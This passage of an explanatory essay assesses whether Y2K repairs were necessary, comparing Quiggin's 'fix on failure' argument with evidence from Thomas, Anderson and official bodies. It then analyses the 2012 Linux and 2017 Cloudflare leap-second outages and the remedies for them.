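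Embedded systems worried forecasters most, because owners often could not repair them without scrapping the equipment around them. Quiggin replies that changing a battery can reset a device's clock, so a device that could not work with a wrong date would already have failed. This is a good argument about devices that need the correct date, but it is weaker for devices that fail only on one particular date value. The smelter's controllers failed only on day 366, so a clock reset to another day would not have revealed the fault.

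Forecasters also feared that thousands of failures at midnight would set off a cascade. Quiggin thought the failures would be spread over many months, because payroll and accounting programs use both past and future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999.

Quiggin then compares those who prepared with those who did not. Italy's coordinating body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Quiggin says almost nobody in Eastern Europe and the poorer countries did anything. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries, and partly did so. Yet Europe passed midnight without serious trouble, and small firms and schools that had made no repairs had few problems when they reopened. American officials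 suggested that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin finds this plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy. He adds that, on the usual account, the worst trouble should have come where organisations still relied on old mainframes and code from the 1970s and 1980s.

Quiggin's other main evidence is the record of 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000 (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even if all repair work had stopped.

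Quiggin therefore thinks most owners could have waited for a failure and then fixed it. He quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, in which the Council reported that surveys before the rollover had found that more than 70% of companies had already had year 2000 problems, almost all without the public noticing. The Council concluded that companies could fix most such problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin points out that this describes a policy of fix on failure. He thinks the policy would also have suited the vast majority of systems in large organisations, except for a few critical ones that must respond continuously to new data, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

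### Who takes the blame

The repairs may have been largely unnecessary even though so many sensible organisations paid for them. Quiggin argues that the people who made the decisions faced lopsided incentives.

Suppose a repair costs $1 million, and without it there is a 1% chance of a failure costing $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so the organisation is better off waiting. But a manager who waits gets little credit for the saving and has a 1% chance of being blamed for a disaster. Paying for the repair is safe for the manager, because if nothing fails, everyone can say the repair worked.

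Quiggin argues that the law added to the pressure to overspend on repairs in the United States and, to a lesser degree, in other English-speaking countries. Jurors had little sympathy for companies that knowingly ran a small risk, and the year 2000 risk was easy to understand. A company that had skipped the repairs and then suffered a breakdown in early 2000 would almost certainly have lost in court, while nobody sued the companies that overspent. Society would have gained from more scepticism, but the sceptics would have borne most of the consequences if they had been wrong.

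Incentives like these can explain overspending, but they do not show that it happened, because managers would have faced the same incentives if every repair had been essential. The essay *The Millennium Bug*, by Ross Anderson (1999), a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, contains some direct evidence. When the university surveyed its equipment, some departments asked to replace PC models that others planned to keep and reset. One department wanted a new microwave oven for its staff room.

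Anderson also gives an example of the opposite pressure, in which an employee suffered for raising the alarm. In 1986 he worked for a bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit years. His boss, the bank's computer security manager, warned that the package would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits 180 days before the new year. The directors had already approved the package, the response was hostile, and he resigned in February 1987. The bank later spent a fortune correcting the problem. The pressure to overspend that Quiggin describes came later, once auditors, lawyers and newspapers had taken up the subject.

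Quiggin suggests relying less on lawsuits to allocate blame, formally assigning someone to argue the sceptical side, and evaluating preventive programmes after they finish. He doubts these measures would have prevented the excess spending, though they might have reduced it and moved some of the money into general disaster preparation.

In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind about the dispute, and he stands by his own conclusion. In the comments below the article, however, he agrees that for programmers in big organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates, the fault was "a big deal" and the repair effort succeeded. He objects to applying the same approach everywhere. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, yet the official advice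 there extended to checking the microwave ovens. Since the two sides largely agree about critical systems, they are arguing mostly about how many systems were critical.

### The case for the repairs

John Koskinen, who led the American effort, made the strongest claim for the repairs. He said shortly after the rollover that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the world as people knew it would have ended. The International Y2K Cooperation Center made the more moderate claim that, without repairs, the fault would have seriously disrupted financial, business, health and government services and could have interrupted electricity and telecommunications. It also admitted that nobody would ever know the full extent of the threat, because organisations had dealt with the most critical problems.

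Thomas relies largely on faults that engineers found in tests. These included a British anti-aircraft missile that would not have fired, errors that could have made ships lose steering, and an error on BP's oil platforms that the company thought justified its entire programme. These findings are good evidence that those systems needed repair, but weaker evidence of the total harm the repairs prevented, because a clock test doesn't show what a machine's operators would do next. The Cooperation Center thought people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. It observed that in equipment with embedded processors, a "failure" often meant that managers lacked correct information while the service carried on.

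Thomas gives several reasons why the damage was much lighter than feared. Large companies in the major supply chains had repaired their own systems and the links between them, which prevented cascading failures. Systems also depended on one another less tightly than expected, supply chains had some redundancy, and suppliers, consultants and journalists had exaggerated the threat. Only the first of these reasons supports the view that the repairs prevented serious harm. The others would have made the outcome milder than expected even without repairs, so Thomas is closer to Quiggin on this point than their tone suggests.

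The Senate committee judged that the spending was justified because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999, when organisations had to decide, had convinced it that the risks of inaction were too serious. The decision to spend could have been right even if later evidence showed that much of the work was unnecessary. Quiggin believes that this evidence was already available in early 1999, so his criticism is partly about the same period. But by his own account, the chance of a cheap solution had passed by then and organisations had committed much of the money.

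In a March 2000 article, Robin Guenier, who ran the British campaign body Taskforce 2000, compared the repairs to fire insurance, which homeowners do not regret buying just because their house has not burned down. He added that insurance companies, whose business is assessing risk, had refused to cover year 2000 failures except on nearly impossible terms. A precaution can be sensible even if no disaster follows, but the comparison does not show that the repairs were sensible at any price, because a homeowner can also pay too much for insurance.

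Guenier also raised a point against his own side. Large computing projects usually run late and miss things, so he doubted that every repair programme in the developed world had finished on time without overlooking anything important. Yet few major problems followed. He conceded that the threat might have been smaller than it seemed and that companies might have spent too much. If, for example, 10,000 systems could each have caused a serious disruption if left unrepaired, and programmers had fixed 99% of them, 100 would have remained. Operators might have contained some of the disruptions, but it is difficult to see how all 100 could have passed unnoticed.

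### What late starters borrowed from others

People who argue that the repairs prevented serious harm have to explain why countries and firms that made few repairs also had few problems. Their main answer is that others had done much of the repair work for them.

A manufacturer that corrects a product for its most demanding customers can send the same correction to everyone else. An article in The Conversation argues that software patches distributed worldwide protected people who had not prepared, including many in South Korea and Russia, but it gives no figures. Anderson's survey offers some support, because the makers of all the university's affected major capital equipment, such as its magnetic resonance scanners, supplied patches in time. He was not surprised, since the customers would otherwise have sued. The lawsuits that Quiggin blames for wasteful spending may therefore also have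 encouraged suppliers to issue patches that everyone could use. But a patch helps only the owners who install it, and no supplier could correct a payroll program that an Italian ministry had written for itself.

Late starters could also use what others had learned. According to the Cooperation Center, when the work began nobody knew where in a power plant, telephone system, lift or chemical works a dangerous processor might be. Testing showed that serious risks existed in only a small number of situations, and late starters did not have to repeat those tests. Repairs had also become much cheaper by then.

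The Senate committee adds that observers probably underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999, and how much multinational companies had influenced preparations where they operated. Some countries began so late that they could only make contingency plans, and their staff switched equipment to manual operation or stood by to deal with failures. This was a form of "fix on failure", but it was much safer than waiting for a fault nobody expects, because engineers were already on site.

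Quiggin replies that borrowing does not fit with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia should not have borrowed too, if borrowing worked for Italy.

The inconsistency is smaller than he suggests. Engineers who started early had to check every device because they did not know which models were safe. Once they published their results, other owners of the same model could look them up. But this sharing often worked badly. Anderson describes hundreds of British hospitals, medical schools and research institutes writing to the same equipment suppliers and receiving the same evasive letters. The Medical Devices Agency, the government body responsible for the safety of such equipment, had refused to set up a general clearing house because it could not verify the information.

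His question about Australia has more force. A small country could have waited without much delaying the development of tools elsewhere, and it would probably have saved money, but it would have risked others finishing late or producing results that didn't apply to its own systems. Waiting would have been bad advice for everyone at once, since somebody had to run the first tests. Brown and Campbell (1999), two economists at the US Department of Commerce, made a related point in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, that a firm's private decision about repairs can help or harm the rest of society. If Italy did well because it drew on American work, then Australia may have spent too much, but the benefits of the American repairs include preventing some harm in Italy.

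### Spending per telephone line

Quiggin's comparison between countries depends on some of them having done very little. The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to measure how much each country had done by dividing IDC's estimate of its 1999 spending on the year 2000 problem by its number of telephone lines. The lines stood in for computers and other digital systems, which nobody had counted reliably. Thomas reproduces the figures for three countries.

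| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy made repairs at half the American rate, so it cannot show what happens when a modern economy makes none. Guenier also insisted that Italy's government and large companies had not ignored the problem. Less than two months before the rollover, however, his own organisation had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks.

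However, the index covers only 1999, and about three-quarters of the $134 billion that IDC estimated for all American spending fell outside that year. Spread over the same telephone lines, the American total comes to about $780 a line. If Italy spent nothing before 1999, the United States outspent it per line by a factor of about eight. If Italy's earlier spending was as large relative to its 1999 spending as America's was, the factor is about two. These figures are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth, though Italy's late start suggests a factor above two.

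Telephone lines are also a crude proxy for computers, because a line to a farmhouse counts as much as a line to a bank. Spending is a crude measure of repair, because a dollar corrected far more code in 1999 than in 1996 and some of the money only replaced old machines sooner.

Across the 50 countries in the index, spending ranged from $2 a line in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Bulgaria is a better example than Italy of a country that did almost nothing, but it is less comparable to the United States. The Cooperation Center found that countries more dependent on computers generally spent proportionately more, so countries that resembled the United States had usually made substantial repairs.

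The ideal comparison would be a heavily computerised country that made almost no repairs. South Korea may come closest. Some time after 1996, Anderson heard that companies there were doing nothing while British companies with similar equipment were spending hundreds of millions of pounds. He commented that they could not both be right. But he does not report what the Korean companies did in 1999, when late starters were catching up quickly.

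The index is more useful for judging the spending than the harm. Italy achieved much the same visible result as the United States for less money per line, probably partly because the Americans spent too much and partly because their early spending had made the Italian repairs cheaper.

### What the quiet of 1999 could prove

The inference from 1999 has a statistical limit even if one accepts its premises. Suppose that N critical failures were due worldwide, that 35% of them belonged to 1999 and the rest to 2000, and that they would happen independently. The chance of seeing none in 1999 is then about

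e^(−0.35N)

This chance is 5% when N is 8.6, so a year without critical failures would rule out a total above about nine with 95% confidence. Five or six critical failures would still be possible in 2000, which is more than Quiggin's figure of zero but far short of a global catastrophe.

The repairs weaken the inference much more, because a good year for partly repaired systems doesn't show how unrepaired ones would have behaved. Programmers had already corrected many of the systems that had to handle 2000 dates while it was still 1999. If they had removed 90% of the critical faults due in 1999, the same quiet record would be consistent with as many as 86 critical faults before any repairs, about 56 of them due in 2000.

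Quiggin could answer that he was asking a narrower question, since his estimate of zero assumed no *additional* repairs and so already allowed for the work done by 1999. But repair teams had good reason to start with the programs that would fail earliest, so in mid-1999 the programs due to fail in 2000 were probably in a worse state than those that had already had to handle dates in 2000. According to GAO's *Telecommunications Y2K Readiness* (1999), the large American telephone companies expected to finish their Y2K work by the end of September, and the smaller ones expected to continue into the last quarter.

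Some kinds of system also had to handle year-2000 dates earlier than others. Accounting and forecasting software met them before 2000, while a controller that read only the current date could not fail because of the date until midnight at the rollover. Gartner's chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, shows a separate spike for embedded systems at that point, so Gartner's estimate that 35% of all failures would come in 1999 is a poor guide to those systems. Quiggin's 25-year retrospective gives the estimate as around 30%, which barely affects this point.

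There is good support for fix on failure in ordinary business software that fails visibly and at different times. Quiggin notes that some poorly prepared organisations had begun their 2000 financial year in 1999 without significant trouble. The Council's survey is stronger evidence because most of the companies had already had failures, which removes the need to guess whether a repair had prevented one. Their staff had dealt with the problems before many people noticed.

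### Forecasts made before the date

Sceptical forecasts from before 2000 deserve more weight than later claims that the threat was exaggerated, which are easy to make once it has passed. Quiggin published such forecasts in 1999. Anderson's account is particularly useful because he was worried at first. In 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because he thought there might be chaos.

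In July 1998 he gave the university these rough probabilities:

- 5% for serious disruption across Britain, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours
- 15% for lesser but still significant disruption, such as the failure of utilities in some areas
- 60% for indirect disruption from business failures overseas
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

By December 1999 he was much less worried, mainly because of Cambridge University's survey. More than 100 departments and institutes and about 30 colleges each listed their systems and tested them or asked the suppliers about them. They were a varied sample of small and medium-sized organisations, which between them treated patients, ran particle accelerators, operated aircraft for aerial photography and provided accommodation.

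Most of the university's systems were fine. Staff could correct most of the faulty ones by resetting the date after the new year. Other faults did not matter to users. For example, a heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors interpret the tape immediately and keep only their report. Faults in a few homemade instruments would inconvenience only the researchers who had built them. Some equipment needed patches, which the suppliers provided. The university replaced equipment that would fail and had no patch, including several radiation counters, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms.

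Anderson found nothing in this last group that would have caused a catastrophe if ignored until January. If an electronic door system failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The worst worry was the central accounting system, whose replacement was running late, so the staff patched the old one. Some departments still had faulty systems of their own, but they could process orders from before and after the new year on separate machines. In an emergency they could write cheques by hand, since even Anderson's own laboratory issued only 200 to 300 a month. He concluded that the university would have been little worse off if it had done nothing, and that the average small business owner who was doing nothing was behaving rationally.

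The survey is a limited guide to the economy. A university can send its students home, and Anderson proposed teaching the lost term in the summer, as Cambridge had done in times of plague. A bank can't suspend its work in this way, and he still thought that a bank might collapse. The real faults were also concentrated in the medical and life-science departments. Anderson judged faults by whether staff could find a workaround, which assumes that they would notice the failure, but the PathLAN hospitals did not notice theirs for months.

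Anderson also had evidence from the early 1990s, when a bomb at Bishopsgate in London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms and left some banks unable to reach their data for days. Nobody reported that a firm had gone out of business, although research sponsored by hardware companies had claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of mass bankruptcy. It is weaker evidence about a synchronized failure, because the Bishopsgate firms could call on engineers and equipment from elsewhere. If every district had lost its computers on the same morning, firms would have waited far longer for repairs.

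The Australian Treasury was sceptical too. In March 1999 Australia's foreign ministry told the cabinet of estimates that up to half the world's governments and companies would suffer at least one critical failure, and the total cost could reach $3.2 trillion. It also said almost 40% of Australia's trade was with countries at high or extreme risk, including Japan and Germany. According to a Canberra Times report on cabinet papers released by the National Archives, the Treasury called this "overly pessimistic" and expected a small economic effect. It thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence.

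The Treasury predicted the outcome correctly. One reason for its forecast was that firms knew the date in advance and had time to plan how to keep production going. Because the Treasury assumed that firms would prepare, the forecast's accuracy is not evidence of what would have happened if no one had.

By late 1999, officials and sceptics were predicting roughly the same outcome. The International Y2K Cooperation Center expected many errors whose combined effect would be "moderate", E-Commerce Times reported. The Center attributed this to a great deal of hard work, the limited use of digital controls in most infrastructure, and society's general resilience. Only the first of these was a result of the repair programme. Because the two sides' forecasts were so similar, nobody could tell from the outcome which side had the better explanation.

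### Which systems needed repair in advance

The case for advance repair depends heavily on how common the fault was. If inspecting a device costs c and a fraction f of the devices have a harmful fault, the owner pays an average of c ÷ f to find each faulty device. The search is worthwhile only if a failure would do more harm than that.

If inspecting an embedded chip cost $500, finding each faulty one would have cost about $17,000 to $25,000 at the 2% to 3% failure rate that forecasters expected in early 1999. A factory or power company could easily justify that. At Kraft's rate of three in 832, the cost rises to about $139,000, and at the later estimate of one in 100,000, it is $50 million. An inspection programme that was reasonable on the early forecasts could therefore look absurd a year later, although people had to test many devices to discover that the forecasts were wrong.

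Many old business programs compared or subtracted dates, so a search of a payroll or insurance system would usually find something to correct.

Fix on failure also works only if somebody notices the fault, users can manage while they wait, and engineers can repair the failed systems quickly enough. An anonymous commenter on Quiggin's retrospective, who claimed to have worked on laboratory software in the 1990s, said colleagues had found faults that would have affected a company handling tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples perish and some tests are urgent, so if the systems had failed simultaneously, later repairs could not have undone all the harm from the backlog. Nobody has verified the story, but the reasoning is sound and the PathLAN case supports it.

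| Type of system | Better policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large payroll, benefit and banking systems | Repair in advance | Faults were common, and correcting a large program can take months |
| Safety and weapons systems | Repair in advance | The first failure could be the one that does the harm |
| Medical and other systems that can give plausible wrong answers | Repair in advance | Staff may not notice the failure |
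| Large networks of identical terminals | Repair in advance | Every terminal can stop on the same day |
| Stand-alone PCs, office equipment and small firms' accounts | Fix on failure | Staff could reset the date or work by hand |
| Embedded controllers in factories and utilities | Test a sample of each model, then decide | Harmful faults were rare but could be costly |

Quiggin would probably dispute some of the entries for advance repair. In the same comments he accepts repair for systems such as satellite navigation, but not for programs that calculate capital gains tax, because errors in such calculations are common and people correct them afterwards. That is reasonable if a few taxpayers receive wrong bills, but less convincing if a tax office sends out millions of them in one week.

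Without the repairs, many large organisations would probably have had weeks or months of trouble with payments and records, and some people would have come to serious harm. The evidence for a general collapse of electricity, telephones and food supplies is much weaker. Much of the checking in small firms and offices was probably unnecessary, but nobody has broken down the worldwide spending by type of system, so the fraction wasted is unknown.

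### The missing evidence

Governments showed little interest in finding out whether the repairs had prevented serious harm. Quiggin complained in 2005 that the only official report published in Australia was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The American report was longer but mainly summarized the Council's activities. In his retrospective, Quiggin still knew of almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how dangerous the fault had been or which response was worth its cost.

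A useful study would have needed a list of systems with the type and age of each, whether and when its owner repaired it, what happened at the rollover, and how long recovery took. Organisations had collected some of this information, but the Senate committee complained in February 1999 that many industry surveys remained secret, and that relying on companies to report their own readiness was like letting students grade their own tests. The Cooperation Center found that most private bodies with databases of test results would not share the details.

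Japan came closest to a full record of what went wrong. In a discussion recorded in the Japanese foreign ministry's *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, Japan's national coordinator, Kaoru Ishikawa, said that institutions in even the remotest regions had to report any problem that might be connected with the year 2000. The Cooperation Center's director replied that most other countries had probably asked only for reports of serious problems. If Japan had also recorded which systems their owners had repaired, researchers could have compared repaired and unrepaired systems of the same kind in the same country.

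An experiment would have been better still. A government could have chosen 1,000 low-risk controllers at random and left them unrepaired. Three or four would have failed at Kraft's rate, but probably none at a rate of one in 100,000.

Engineers could have set the clock forward on unrepaired copies of critical systems and asked the operators to keep the service running for a week. This would have shown how much harm a fault caused, as well as revealing the fault. Companies had little reason to pay for such an exercise, because they could repair a fault once a clock test had exposed it.

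## Leap-second outages in 2012 and 2017

The year 2000 came only once, so nobody could repeat it with some systems repaired and others left alone. Leap seconds provide repeated evidence, because timekeepers have added 27 of them since 1972. Software has still failed, despite months of warning each time. Two of the best-documented failures came with the leap seconds of 30 June 2012 and 31 December 2016, the second just as 2017 began.

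### Why some minutes have 61 seconds

Civil clocks follow Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which counts seconds with atomic clocks. Astronomers also use a time scale called UT1, which follows the Earth's slightly irregular rotation. Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026) puts the average solar day of the last 20 years at about 24 hours and 0.6 milliseconds. The extra 0.6 milliseconds a day adds up to 0.22 seconds a year (0.0006 × 365), so at this rate UTC gets a full second ahead of UT1 about every four and a half years.

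Timekeepers kept the two scales within 0.9 seconds of each other by occasionally adding a leap second to UTC. According to Discover Magazine's *Timekeepers Ditch Leap Second Over Concerns of Digital Chaos*, they needed to do this almost every year in the 1970s and 1980s. The Earth then sped up slightly, and no leap second was needed between the end of 1998 and the end of 2005.

The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) decides when to add a leap second. Every six months it publishes a bulletin, quoted in Feedbagel's *IERS Announces No Leap Second Will Be Added in June 2026*, covering the next possible date, at the end of June or December.

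A leap second adds 23:59:60 to UTC between 23:59:59 and 00:00:00. It occurs at the same instant everywhere. The leap second of 30 June 2012 came just before 8 p.m. in New York and just before 10 a.m. on Sunday 1 July in Sydney. A leap second therefore allows no rescue like the one in 1992, when the Tandem clocks failed one time zone after another.

### A second with no number of its own

Most servers keep Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. The POSIX standard, which defines Unix time, assumes that every day has exactly 86,400 seconds, which makes the count easy to convert into a date. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* suggests that Unix time is meant to meet two goals that sometimes conflict. A day with a leap second has 86,401 seconds, so the count cannot both include every second and stay in step with the calendar.

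Linux stays in step with the calendar by using one number twice. At the end of 2016 its count ran like this:

| UTC | Unix time on Linux |
|---|---|
| 23:59:58 | 1483228798 |
| 23:59:59 | 1483228799 |
| 23:59:60 | 1483228799 |
| 00:00:00 | 1483228800 |

Computers also record fractions of a second, so the clock in effect jumped from 1483228799.999 back to 1483228799.000. A program that read the time just before the jump and again just after would have got an earlier time on the second reading.

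### The Linux failure of 30 June 2012

The 2012 fault was in the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system, which runs on a large share of the internet's servers. One part of the kernel keeps the date and time, and another, the high-resolution timer code, wakes programs when their waiting time ends. The timer code had its own copy of the difference between the wall clock and a steady internal count. The kernel refreshed that copy whenever an administrator set the clock.

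At the leap second, the timekeeping code moved the clock back by one second without refreshing the copy. John Stultz, who maintained the code, gave this explanation when he proposed a fix the next day. The kernel's developers had removed the refresh from the leap-second code in 2007 because it could lock up the machine, and that repair helped cause this fault.

After midnight the timer code was therefore a second ahead of the clock. Suppose a program requested a wait of 0.1 seconds when the clock read 00:05:10.0. The wait was due to end at 00:05:10.1, but the timer code's time was already 00:05:11.0, so the wait ended immediately. The program had nothing to do and requested another 0.1 seconds, with the same result, repeating this loop as fast as the processor allowed. A five-second wait lasted four seconds, which rarely mattered. The worst affected programs were those that relied on many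 short waits, including MySQL databases and software written in Java.

The fault outlasted the leap second, because the copy stayed wrong until something refreshed it. A server could run at full load for hours. Sheeri Cabral, a database administrator at Mozilla, published a command that cured it:

`date -s "$(date)"`

This reads the current time and sets the clock to it, which worked because setting the clock by any means made the kernel refresh the timer code's copy. Restarting the machine also worked, but it interrupted whatever the machine was doing. Stultz's patch restored the missing refresh in a form that could not lock up the kernel.

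Setnam Shemar of Britain's National Physical Laboratory recalls in *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026) that Reddit and LinkedIn had outages and Qantas flights were delayed. Qantas relied on the travel technology company Amadeus's reservation and check-in system, Altéa, and its staff had to check passengers in by hand. Reddit and Qantas are very different businesses, but both depended on the same few lines of kernel code.

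Processors use more electricity when they are busy. Hetzner, a German server rental company, told its customers that its power consumption had risen by about one megawatt that night. If a server draws an extra 100 watts at full load, that increase would mean about 10,000 servers were caught in the loop. Hetzner asked customers to check their machines because it could not log in to fix the servers they controlled.

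### Cloudflare's failure of 1 January 2017

Cloudflare carries traffic for many other companies' websites and answers DNS queries, which turn a site's name into the numerical address of a server. In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming traces Cloudflare's failure to the belief that time cannot go backwards.

Some customers give Cloudflare the numerical address of their server, while others give a second name, in a CNAME record, and Cloudflare has to look up its address. Each of its data centres had several machines, called resolvers, to do these lookups, so that one could take over from another. RRDNS, the company's own DNS software, sent most lookups to whichever resolvers had been quickest. It measured their speed by reading the clock before and after each lookup and subtracting.

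A lookup normally took a few milliseconds. If one took 5 milliseconds and the clock went back a second in the middle of it, RRDNS calculated:

5 − 1,000 = −995 milliseconds

RRDNS smoothed its measurements, so a single negative measurement did no harm, but a few could make the smoothed value negative. RRDNS then passed this value to a function that picks a random number below a given limit. The function does not accept a negative limit, so the call caused a panic, which is how a program in the Go language abruptly halts after a serious error. RRDNS caught the panic and kept running, but the lookup failed.

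The spare resolvers were all working, but they didn't help because the fault was in the code that chose between them, and every data centre ran that code.

At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare were affected, and less than 1% of web requests resulted in an error. Strowes, in *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second*, gives the 0.2% as a share of CNAME queries. Graham-Cumming gives it as a share of all DNS queries, and since only CNAME queries could fail, their failure rate must have been higher.

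The engineers heard about the problem at 00:10 UTC and had confirmed it by 00:34. They put a fix on one machine at 00:55 and on one data centre at 01:03. The worst-affected data centre had it by 01:23, and they began sending it everywhere at 01:48. The last errors stopped at 06:45. The company used a staggered rollout even in an emergency, taking 53 minutes to get from the first machine to the general release. The delay was reasonable because more than 99% of requests were still succeeding, and a bad fix sent everywhere at once could have stopped those too.

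The fix changed one character so that, if the clock went backwards, RRDNS would discard its measurements of a resolver's speed and start again. As in 2012, a one-second event had left a wrong value in memory that kept causing failures for hours.

### Why months of warning were not enough

The IERS bulletin gives owners the date of a leap second, but they still have to find out which of their programs will mishandle it. This is harder than it was for the year 2000, when repair teams could search their code for words such as "year" and "century". Rob Seaman, who had led the year 2000 repairs to IRAF, a widely used astronomy package, later searched it for anything that depended on UTC. *An Inventory of UTC Dependencies for IRAF* (Seaman, 2011) reports that the term "leap second" appears in none of the package's files, although hundreds of them deal with time. Cloudflare's faulty line did not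 contain the term either; it subtracted one time from another, as thousands of harmless lines do.

Testing can miss the fault too, even when an engineer tests the right program with the right clock setting. A lookup's measured duration can be negative only if the lookup is in progress when the clock steps back. If each lookup takes 5 milliseconds, a test machine that makes ten a second has one in progress about 5% of the time (10 × 0.005), so a simulated leap second would usually not reveal the fault. A busy server that makes 1,000 a second would have about five in progress at any moment.

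Large fleets of machines normally expose rare faults without planned tests. If a defect appears once in every million requests, a busy company sees it every day on a few machines, and its programmers fix it. A leap-second defect can stay hidden for years because nothing triggers it, and then the leap second triggers it on every machine at once. After the 2012 failure, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told *Wired* that this was a classic case of code that hardly ever runs, so users do not test it in normal conditions.

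Only three leap seconds occurred between the start of 2012 and the end of 2016. Between them, companies rewrote programs, bought new equipment and changed kernels, so getting through one leap second was weak evidence that they would get through the next. Strowes found that the event "always unearths bugs and issues". The third leap second also led Cisco to report a bug in some versions of its router software.

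Both outages were partial. Many computers ran Linux in 2012 without entering the loop, and Cloudflare answered nearly all its queries in 2017, so neither outage supports a forecast of general collapse. They are evidence, though, that a known date and a competent owner are not enough to prevent failure.

### Clocks that only move forward

The most direct remedy is to measure intervals with a monotonic clock instead of the wall clock. A monotonic clock counts steadily from some arbitrary point, such as when the machine started, and never goes back. If RRDNS had used one, it would have measured a 5-millisecond lookup as 5 milliseconds even during the leap second. The short waits that looped in 2012 were also tied to the wall clock, while the timer code handled waits on the monotonic clock correctly.

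Programmers had to know to ask for a monotonic clock, however, and in some languages they could not. Go had no monotonic clock available to ordinary programs when Cloudflare's software failed. Its developers added one to the existing function for reading the time in version 1.9, in August 2017, so programs that subtracted two readings would now use it automatically. Owners who rebuilt their software with the new version got the correction without having to find the faulty lines. Like suppliers' patches before 2000, the correction helped only those who applied it.

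A monotonic clock cannot give the date, and its readings cannot be compared between machines because each machine starts counting at a different moment. So databases, logs and payment records still need UTC.

### Spreading the second over a day

Google took a different approach and hid the leap second from its programs. Its time servers run very slightly slow for a day, so that by the end they have absorbed the extra second and agree with UTC again. This is called smearing. Spreading one second over 24 hours changes the speed of the clock by

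1 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.0000116, or 11.6 parts per million

A measurement of one minute is then wrong by about 0.7 milliseconds, which affects few programs. The clock never shows 23:59:60 and never goes backwards, so the kernel's leap-second code does not run and a line of code like Cloudflare's does not fail. An organisation can change its time servers to protect its whole fleet, including programs with faults it does not know about. For an owner with thousands of programs, this takes far less work than inspecting each one.

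The weakness of smearing is that organisations do it differently, which can produce the negative durations it was supposed to prevent. Google has used a smear from noon to noon UTC, with the leap second in the middle. Meta has described one that starts at midnight and lasts 17 hours. Just after the leap second, a clock on Google's plan is half a second ahead of UTC and a clock on Meta's is a full second ahead. If a computer on Meta's plan sends a message at midnight UTC, it stamps the message 00:00:01.0. If a computer on Google's plan receives it a tenth of a second later, it stamps the arrival 00:00:00.6. A program that subtracts the sending time from the arrival time gets a duration of −0.4 seconds.

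In its *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026), the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates world timekeeping, objects to this inconsistency. It adds that a smeared second is no longer a standard second, which matters to anyone who uses the signal to measure frequency. A common smear would remove the inconsistency, but its seconds would still not be standard. It would also require every provider to change its method at the same time, and engineers would need to make sure that no computer took its time from both smeared and ordinary servers.

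### The prospect of removing a second

Every leap second so far has added a second. The Earth's rotation has recently sped up, which raised the possibility that timekeepers would have to remove a second, called a negative leap second. Clocks would then go straight from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00. In March 2025, a workshop that included experts on the Earth's rotation estimated a 30% probability that a negative leap second would be needed by 2035.

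Experience with added leap seconds is only a limited guide to what would happen if one were removed, because the error goes the other way. A 5-millisecond lookup spanning the removed second would appear to take 1,005 milliseconds. RRDNS would have treated its resolvers as slow, but it would not have panicked. Other programs that survived all 27 additions could fail for the first time. For example, a job scheduled for exactly 23:59:59 might never start, and a short deadline could expire before the work had begun.

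An industry standards group tried removing a second and several systems failed, according to a *WIRED* report relayed in Emarat Al Youm's *وداعاً للثانية الكبيسة.. العالم يغيّر طريقة ضبط ساعته* (2026). According to BIPM's draft, most critical infrastructure is unprepared, and the estimated cost of getting ready, for industries that depend on precise time, is about the same as that of their year 2000 preparations. Because the year 2000 figures are so uncertain, this estimate is only a rough indication of scale.

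The IERS gives about six months' notice, while large repair programmes before 2000 took years, so owners could not sensibly have waited to see whether the event would happen. They would have had to start work early and pay for it in full, even though the event had only a 30% chance of happening by 2035.

### Ending the leap second

Timekeepers also had the option to stop using leap seconds. Unlike the arrival of the year 2000, a leap second happens only because an international rule requires it. Changing the rule would remove the trigger for every system at once, without anyone having to find the latent faults first.

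In November 2022, the General Conference on Weights and Measures, in which BIPM's member states vote, decided that by 2035 it would raise the permitted gap between UTC and UT1 enough for UTC to run without adjustment for at least a century. The vote was nearly unanimous, according to Jordan News' *The leap second will be retired (a decade from now)*. The conference left the size of the new gap to be decided later.

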